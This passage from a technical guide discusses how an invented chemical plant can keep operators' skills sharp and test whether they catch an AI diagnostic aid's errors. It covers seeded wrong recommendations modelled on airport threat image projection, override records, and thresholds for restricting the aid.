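| Trainees diagnose 60 exchangers before they get the aid | 20 extra hours per trainee and 10 hours of a senior engineer's time | None, so a test should decide when they are ready | A trainee can explain the aid's diagnosis but not produce one |

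The first time estimate assumes an unaided diagnosis takes ten minutes and replaces a three-minute check. The last assumes a trainee needs 40 minutes per exchanger instead of 20, and a senior engineer spends ten minutes reviewing each diagnosis.

Only the simulator interval has much evidence behind it, and that evidence concerns people who had stopped using a skill completely. Besides the four-month result for pilots, *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, keyhole surgery skills after six to eight months, and skill at inserting dialysis catheters after a year. Most of the studies tested novices or recent graduates. Experienced operators may keep their skills longer, because *Surgery and technical skill decay* (de Andres Crespo,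 Lykoudis and colleagues, 2025) found that the loss depends on the task, the length of the break and how well the person knew the skill beforehand. Four months is therefore a cautious starting point, which the plant can lengthen if scores hold up.

Recording a diagnosis before seeing the AI's recommendation is the measure that takes the least extra effort for type B, because it turns every check into practice. Sánchez also recommends forming hypotheses before consulting an AI, but nobody has tested that conceptual framework as a way to preserve skill. Trainees may also benefit from feedback on how they use the AI. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), people who received such feedback while using an AI assistant did about as well on a later unaided test as people who had never had an assistant. The feedback therefore seems to prevent harm rather than add skill.

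None of this guarantees situation awareness, because operators can practise in a simulator and still not know what the reactor is doing during a given shift. Casner and colleagues suggest more active monitoring but doubt whether people can keep their minds on automation that seldom fails. The plant could ask operators to predict the reactor temperature half an hour ahead, a few times per shift. Each prediction takes a minute, and worsening predictions would show that an operator is losing track of the process. No experiment described here tested this, so the plant would have to try it out.

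### A schedule for the invented plant

One type A case in eight is 3 of the 24 in a shift. The simplest method is to hide the aid's diagnosis until the operator has recorded their own. But if the screen still shows that something is wrong with tank 4, the operator practises diagnosing faults but not noticing them. A better method is to hide all type A advice for one eighth of the shift, a 90-minute block, which also contains three cases on average. The aid keeps running, and the supervisor sees its advice and steps in if the operator misses something urgent. Type C advice still goes straight to the operator. The block should come at random times, because operators who could choose the time would reasonably pick the quietest part of the night.

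These cases also show how accurate operators are without the aid, which the plant needs to know for its reliance rules. An operator who works 15 shifts a month gets 45 unaided cases in that time. That is too few to detect a month-to-month fall in accuracy from 90% to 80%, but comparing one four-month period with another would usually reveal it.

Three unaided cases per shift give operators enough practice with common faults. An operator does 180 of these cases in four months, so a fault that makes up one type A case in 60 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once. A fault that makes up one case in 1,000 would appear about every 22 months, which is far too rarely to maintain the skill. Doing more cases unaided hardly helps with such a rare fault. Even if the operator did half of all cases unaided, it would appear only about every five and a half months on average, and sometimes not for a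 year or more.

The figures are worse if several people share the work. If 20 operators take turns at the aid's screen, each gets about nine unaided cases a month. The limit then rises from one case in 60 to about one in 13, and each operator sees the one-in-1,000 fault about once every nine years.

Operators therefore need a simulator to practise rare faults. If the plant lists 12 of them and each takes 20 minutes including discussion, one round takes four hours. Three rounds a year take 12 hours per operator, or one full shift, and someone else has to cover the console during that time. As in the initial training, one of the 12 should be a runaway reaction for which the aid gives no recommendation.

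Some of the 12 faults should change from round to round. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest, and Casner and colleagues suspect that airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures. The instructor could replace four of the 12 faults in each round and compare scores on the old and new ones. If operators do well only on the old faults, they have memorised the scenarios.

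### Skills that may safely lapse

Maintaining every skill would be wasteful. People have given up many skills to reliable machines, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* acknowledges that people working with AI are often more capable than before, even if they may be less capable without it. None of the 747 pilots still practised navigating by radio beacon alone. Whether that is dangerous depends on how likely they are to need that skill and what else they could do instead.

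The cost can be small enough to favour letting a skill go. Practising one rare fault takes each operator an hour a year, so for 20 operators at €100 an hour it costs €2,000. Suppose the aid fails on that fault once in ten years, and an operator without the skill can safely stop the unit at a cost of €10,000. Letting the skill lapse then costs €1,000 a year on average. The calculation depends on the word "safely", and several conditions have to hold:

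- The aid is more accurate than a practised operator on this task, including during start-up and other unusual conditions.
- The fallback works without the skill, and whatever disables the aid does not disable the fallback too.
- Nobody needs the skill to check the aid's advice or to recognise that the aid has failed.
- The plant tests the fallback regularly, with operators who no longer have the skill.
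- Somebody keeps the skill, or the plant can restore it before the process or the aid changes.

Operators could let the skill of cutting the reactor feed by hand lapse if the separate shutdown system is fast enough and has its own sensors. They could also let the skill of working out a heat balance on paper lapse if independent software does it.

As long as the plant relies on the engineer's check to catch the aid's errors, diagnosing heat exchangers fails the third condition, however accurate the aid becomes. The plant could drop that check and accept the errors, but it should decide this openly rather than discover that the check is gone when an engineer can no longer do the analysis. Even then, it would need a few people who can diagnose from raw data to test the next version of the aid. If they retire before training successors, the plant will have to rely on the supplier's judgement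 of whether the new version is any good.

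## Testing whether errors are caught in operation

A well-trained operator may still miss errors on an ordinary night shift, and a plant's usual records would not show it. Suppose operators reject 1% of type A recommendations. They may be catching every error of an aid that has improved to 99% correct, or half the errors of one that is still 98% correct. They may also be rejecting 1% at random and catching almost no errors. If they reject none, the aid may be making no errors, or the operators may be approving all recommendations whether or not they are correct.

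A change in how often people modify an AI's advice is more informative than the rate alone. Stein suggests that a fall may be an early sign of automation bias, and warns that people who oversee a new aid well may not still do so two years later. But the rate also falls when the supplier improves the model, so the plant has to know how accurate the aid was over the same period.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that the way an AI presents its advice can shift how much evidence people require before they decide, and that measures of accuracy and agreement do not reveal the shift. For example, operators who used to accept one wrong recommendation and reject one correct one per month might now accept two wrong ones and reject no correct ones. Their accuracy would be the same, but they would miss more errors. The plant therefore has to count missed errors and false overrides separately.

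### What to record

| Record | Type A | Type B | Type C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Only during unaided blocks | The engineer's diagnosis from raw data | None |
| Advice | Recommendation, model version and input data | The same | The same |
| Evidence opened | Instrument readings | Temperature and flow trends | Temperature and any listed exception |
| Final decision | Accept, reject or pass on | Accept, reject or use the fallback | Size and time of the feed cut, or the fallback |
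| Later outcome | What the technician finds at the sensor | What maintenance finds in the exchanger | An engineer's replay of the event |

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (Li and Wang, 2026) similarly recommends recording a doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the doctor's final decision, then counting changes from correct to incorrect as well as from incorrect to correct. It also gives a reason to keep the input data. In one experiment, 20 operators scanned the same five patients with an AI ultrasound system, and the AI's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on who did the scanning. An engineer who chooses which days of data the aid analyses could affect its accuracy in the same way.

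Plants often don't record whether an operator was right to reject an AI recommendation. If an operator accepts the AI's advice that a level sensor has drifted, a technician services the sensor and can note whether it had. If the operator rejects the advice, nobody may check the sensor, and a mistaken rejection then goes unrecorded. Rejections are rare enough for the plant to inspect the sensor after every one.

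The record of evidence opened gives a simple score:

share of evidence sampled = relevant readings opened before acting ÷ all relevant readings

Engineers must list the relevant readings for each type of advice. If confirming a clogged heat exchanger takes five trends and the engineer opens four, the score is 0.8. In the training experiments by Bahner and colleagues, some students scored 1 and still followed a wrong diagnosis, so a high score does not prove the check worked. The score also treats all readings as equal. If the unopened trend is the cooling-water flow, the engineer may have missed the only reading that contradicts the diagnosis. Once the screen shows the second sensor's reading beside every type A recommendation, all operators score 1 whether or not they look at it. The score then remains useful mainly for type B.

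### The airport precedent

The most direct test is a *seeded error*, a wrong recommendation that the plant inserts on purpose. Airports have long done something similar with *threat image projection* (TIP). The software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether the threat was a test image. If so, the screener examines the image of the bag again with the added item removed.

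*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners took at one airport over four years. It compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. When a screener's TIP score was one standard deviation higher, the odds of finding the smuggled item were about 1.5 times as high, enough to raise a 79% chance to about 85%. The scores therefore predict how well screeners find real items, but they overstate it, because screeners found a smaller share of the smuggled items (79%) than of the items in the TIP tests.

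A score for one person needs many tests. Buser and colleagues measured *reliability*, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people and not from chance. If a set of tests has reliability *r*, a set *k* times as long should have

*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

so doubling a set with reliability 0.7 gives about 0.82. Roughly 100 tests per screener were enough for 0.7, which is adequate for comparing groups. For results with consequences for the individual, Buser and colleagues advise at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average.

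Some TIP images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 TIP images, and 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners could score well by spotting bad editing, but the effect on scores seems modest. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025), items that lined up badly with the rest of the bag were easier to find, but without that flaw the airport's miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

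Scores rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had improved or had learned the images. As scores approached the maximum, they also distinguished less well between people, and the number of tests needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. The researchers propose replacing the easiest images when the average hit rate nears 90%.

Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked students to find rare letters among similar shapes, and mixed in extra trials that always contained a target. In one experiment, the hit rate for the letter used in most of the extra trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. In another, the hit rate did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the extra trials. The benefit appeared even without feedback, so it came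 mainly from targets seeming more common. This task is very different from plant diagnostics, but if the same holds there, a plant that seeds only sensor-drift errors will improve its operators' detection of those errors and overestimate how many others they catch.

The seeded errors should therefore be varied. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), an experiment on reporting illegal online content, used three kinds of wrong AI advice: plausible but mistaken, too broad, and irrelevant. At the plant, these might be a recommendation that attributes a fault to the wrong sensor on the right tank, one that attributes it to all the tank's instruments, and one about a tank that is out of use. As in training, the plant should use mistakes the aid has actually made. But the log contains mostly mistakes that somebody noticed, so errors drawn from it will be too easy to catch unless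 they include some from a period when engineers checked everything.

### A worked example

Suppose the plant adds one wrong type A recommendation per shift for 50 shifts, and operators catch 40 of the 50. The catch rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%.

The plant assumed that operators would catch 90% of errors when it worked out which equipment was worth checking. If they catch 80%, the break-even loss rises from about €280 to about €310 before counting false overrides, so that rule hardly changes, but twice as many errors get through. With 0.48 real type A errors per shift, operators would let one through about every 10 shifts instead of every 21. At the two ends of the interval, it would be every 6 or every 19 shifts.

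The catch rate means little without the rate of false overrides, in which operators reject correct recommendations. Over the same 50 shifts, the aid gives about 1,176 correct type A recommendations. If operators reject 12 of them, or 1%, they are about 78 times as likely to reject a wrong recommendation as a correct one, which is above the ratio of 49 needed for overrides to improve accuracy. If they reject 36, the ratio falls to 26 and their overrides lower accuracy, even though they still catch 80% of the seeded errors. TIP usually cannot measure the false override rate. At the airport Buser and colleagues studied, the system recorded only the total number of rejections, many of which were for things like oversized bottles.

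Fifty tests among 20 operators give each person only two or three, so the result describes the crew, not any individual. An operator working 15 shifts a month, with one seeded error per shift, would need more than a year to reach the 214 tests that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the airport. To have a good chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of errors caught, the plant would need about 290 seeded errors before the fall and 290 after it. At two shifts a day, each set would take nearly five months.

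The aid's own errors can serve the same purpose as the airport's covert tests. About 24 occur in 50 shifts. If technicians' findings show that operators caught far less than 80% of them, the seeded errors are probably too easy to catch.

### Simulator or live work

| | Simulator | Live work |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A missed error harms nothing | Software must block the action before it reaches the plant |
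| Realism | Operators know they are being watched, and have few other duties | Normal boredom, fatigue and interruptions |
| Consent | Operators can agree to each session | Operators know that tests happen, but not when |
| Error rate | Usually far above the real one | Can stay near the real one, but the test takes months |
| Best use | Type C, rare faults, retesting one person | Types A and B |

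Bye rightly recommends testing combinations of people and AI in simulated conditions before using them. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), professional screeners gave written consent, learned how often a simulated explosives detector was right, and then searched realistic images of bags. When the detector marked the wrong place in a bag, they missed more knives elsewhere in it. A plant could test for the same effect in a simulator by seeding a wrong diagnosis of one pump while another is failing.

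In that test, 24% of the images contained a prohibited item. At three minutes per check, presenting 50 wrong type A recommendations takes about 10 hours with a 24% error rate, but 125 hours with the real rate of 2%. But according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, both hits and false alarms fall when targets are rare, so a simulator with many errors will tend to overstate how often operators catch wrong recommendations and how often they override correct ones.

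Live seeding reduces this distortion but does not remove it. Adding one seeded error per shift raises the share of type A advice that is wrong from 2% to about 6%. Adding one every four shifts keeps the share near 3%, but collecting 50 seeded errors then takes 200 shifts.

For live tests, the plant should add the wrong recommendation to the list and never replace a real one with it, because the real one might be urgent. If the operator accepts the wrong recommendation, the screen should reveal the test before anyone takes a sensor out of service. The supervisor should be able to stop all seeding when the plant is in trouble. For type B, the software can alter the aid's diagnosis of a real case after the engineer has recorded their own, and reveal the change before anyone orders a repair. This takes little extra time and shows directly whether wrong advice changes a correct judgement.

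Operators should know beforehand that the plant seeds errors, roughly how often, and who sees the results. They also need to know that if no message appears after they accept advice, this means only that the advice was not a test. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no test image, and control room operators might likewise take the absence of a message as confirmation that the advice was right.

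### Deliberately mixing good and bad advice

Bye goes further with what he calls a "wild idea", though he is unsure about it. Language models sometimes make things up, and a plant might use this to give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to stay active. The aim is reasonable, because Becker and colleagues' results suggest that people find more errors when errors seem common.

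Adding bad advice is a problem because operators will accept some of it. To make 20% of type A advice wrong, the plant would have to add about 5.4 bad recommendations per shift. Even if this raised the catch rate from 80% to 90%, operators would accept about 0.59 wrong recommendations per shift, six times as many as before. Software could block those errors if the plant knew which recommendations were wrong, but it often would not know this for errors that the model makes up spontaneously.

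With known errors and a block, Bye's idea amounts to seeding errors at a high rate. It would then prevent about 0.05 real errors per shift and require 16 minutes of checking, which costs €27. This is worthwhile only if a real error costs more than about €560 and operators do not start rejecting good advice as well. It might suit a few critical instruments, but it is unsuitable for type C, which operators cannot check.

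### Testing type C

Operators have no evidence that would let them detect wrong type C advice, so the plant cannot score how well they detect it. The plant can instead test whether operators follow the rule and whether the advice is as accurate as the rule assumes.

The plant can answer most of the first question from the log, which shows whether the operator cut the feed by one third within a minute and whether a listed exception should have prevented the cut. Situations that call for the fallback are rare, so the plant has to create them in the simulator, for example by making the aid fail without notice or recommend raising the feed.

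For the second question, an engineer replays each event and judges whether the reactor needed the cut. The plant expects 17 needless cuts in 100 recommendations. If the error rate is still 17%, there is about a 3% chance of seeing 25 or more, so a count that high would be a good reason to investigate. The test is not very sensitive, though, because even if the error rate has risen to 25%, the count will reach 25 only slightly more than half the time.

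Some replays will be inconclusive, and leaving them out could bias the result. If engineers judge 65 cuts necessary and 12 needless and cannot decide on the other 23, the error rate is between 12% and 35%. The plant should also count every runaway reaction for which the aid gave no recommendation.

### Acting on the results

Before installing the aid, the plant should decide which results will lead to which actions. Li and Wang propose that hospitals and manufacturers agree before deployment on alert thresholds, corrective action and how to restore the previous version. The thresholds below are illustrative, and a real plant would set its own based on the harm each error can do.

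| Result | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| An operator catches fewer than 7 of 8 wrong type A recommendations in a simulator retest | Retrain that operator | Training manager |
| The crew catches fewer than 40 of 50 seeded errors, and most of the misses are of one kind | Change the display for that kind of advice | Control-room engineer |
| The catch rate is 15 points lower when the queue exceeds 30 minutes | Cut the volume or add a reviewer | Shift supervisor at once, operations manager for good |
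| At least 25 of 100 feed cuts were needless, or the aid missed a runaway reaction | Restrict the aid: use the fallback for type C, or return to the previous version | Safety engineer |
| Wrong advice could cause serious harm that no back-up system would stop | Withdraw the aid | Any operator at once, safety engineer on its return |

A crew that catches 90% of errors on average has a 1% chance of catching fewer than 40 out of 50. The chance is 42% for a crew that catches 80% and 92% for one that catches 70%. The threshold therefore reliably detects a serious problem but not a moderate one.

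The plant restricts the aid when the number of needless cuts jumps, even though such cuts cost little, because a jump suggests that the aid or the process has changed. The plant then no longer knows how many runaway reactions the aid would miss. The safety engineer should not report to the manager who is responsible for output, because every restriction reduces it. An operator who fails the retest has to requalify, unless most operators miss the same error.

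### When operators fear the results

At many airports, screeners with low TIP scores must retrain and pass a test before resuming work. Buser and colleagues also mention airports that reward or penalise screeners for their scores. A plant that copies these practices can easily make its operators perform worse.

If the plant punishes missed errors but not false overrides, rejecting advice becomes the safe choice for operators. Suppose they respond by rejecting an extra 5% of correct type A recommendations. That adds about 1.2 false overrides per shift, which cost €470 at €400 each. At an 80% catch rate, the real errors that get through cost about €96 per shift at €1,000 each. The extra caution would therefore lose money even if it caught all of them, while the seeded-error score would look excellent.

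Punishment also gives people a reason to hide mistakes. An operator who realises an hour later that a healthy sensor is out of service may quietly return it to service, and the plant then has no record of a real error that it could have used in training and testing. These arguments rest on incentives, not experimental results, but the precautions take little effort. The plant can promise not to punish anyone who promptly reports their own missed error, and can publish seeded-error results only for the whole crew.

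The authorisation already protects operators who follow the rules but reject good advice. However, Stein points out that schedule pressure or damage to a reviewer's reputation can defeat a formal requirement for independent review, and recommends that reviewers record their doubts and disagreements. Auditors should read a sample of these notes, because the same phrase in every note is a sign that checking has become a formality.
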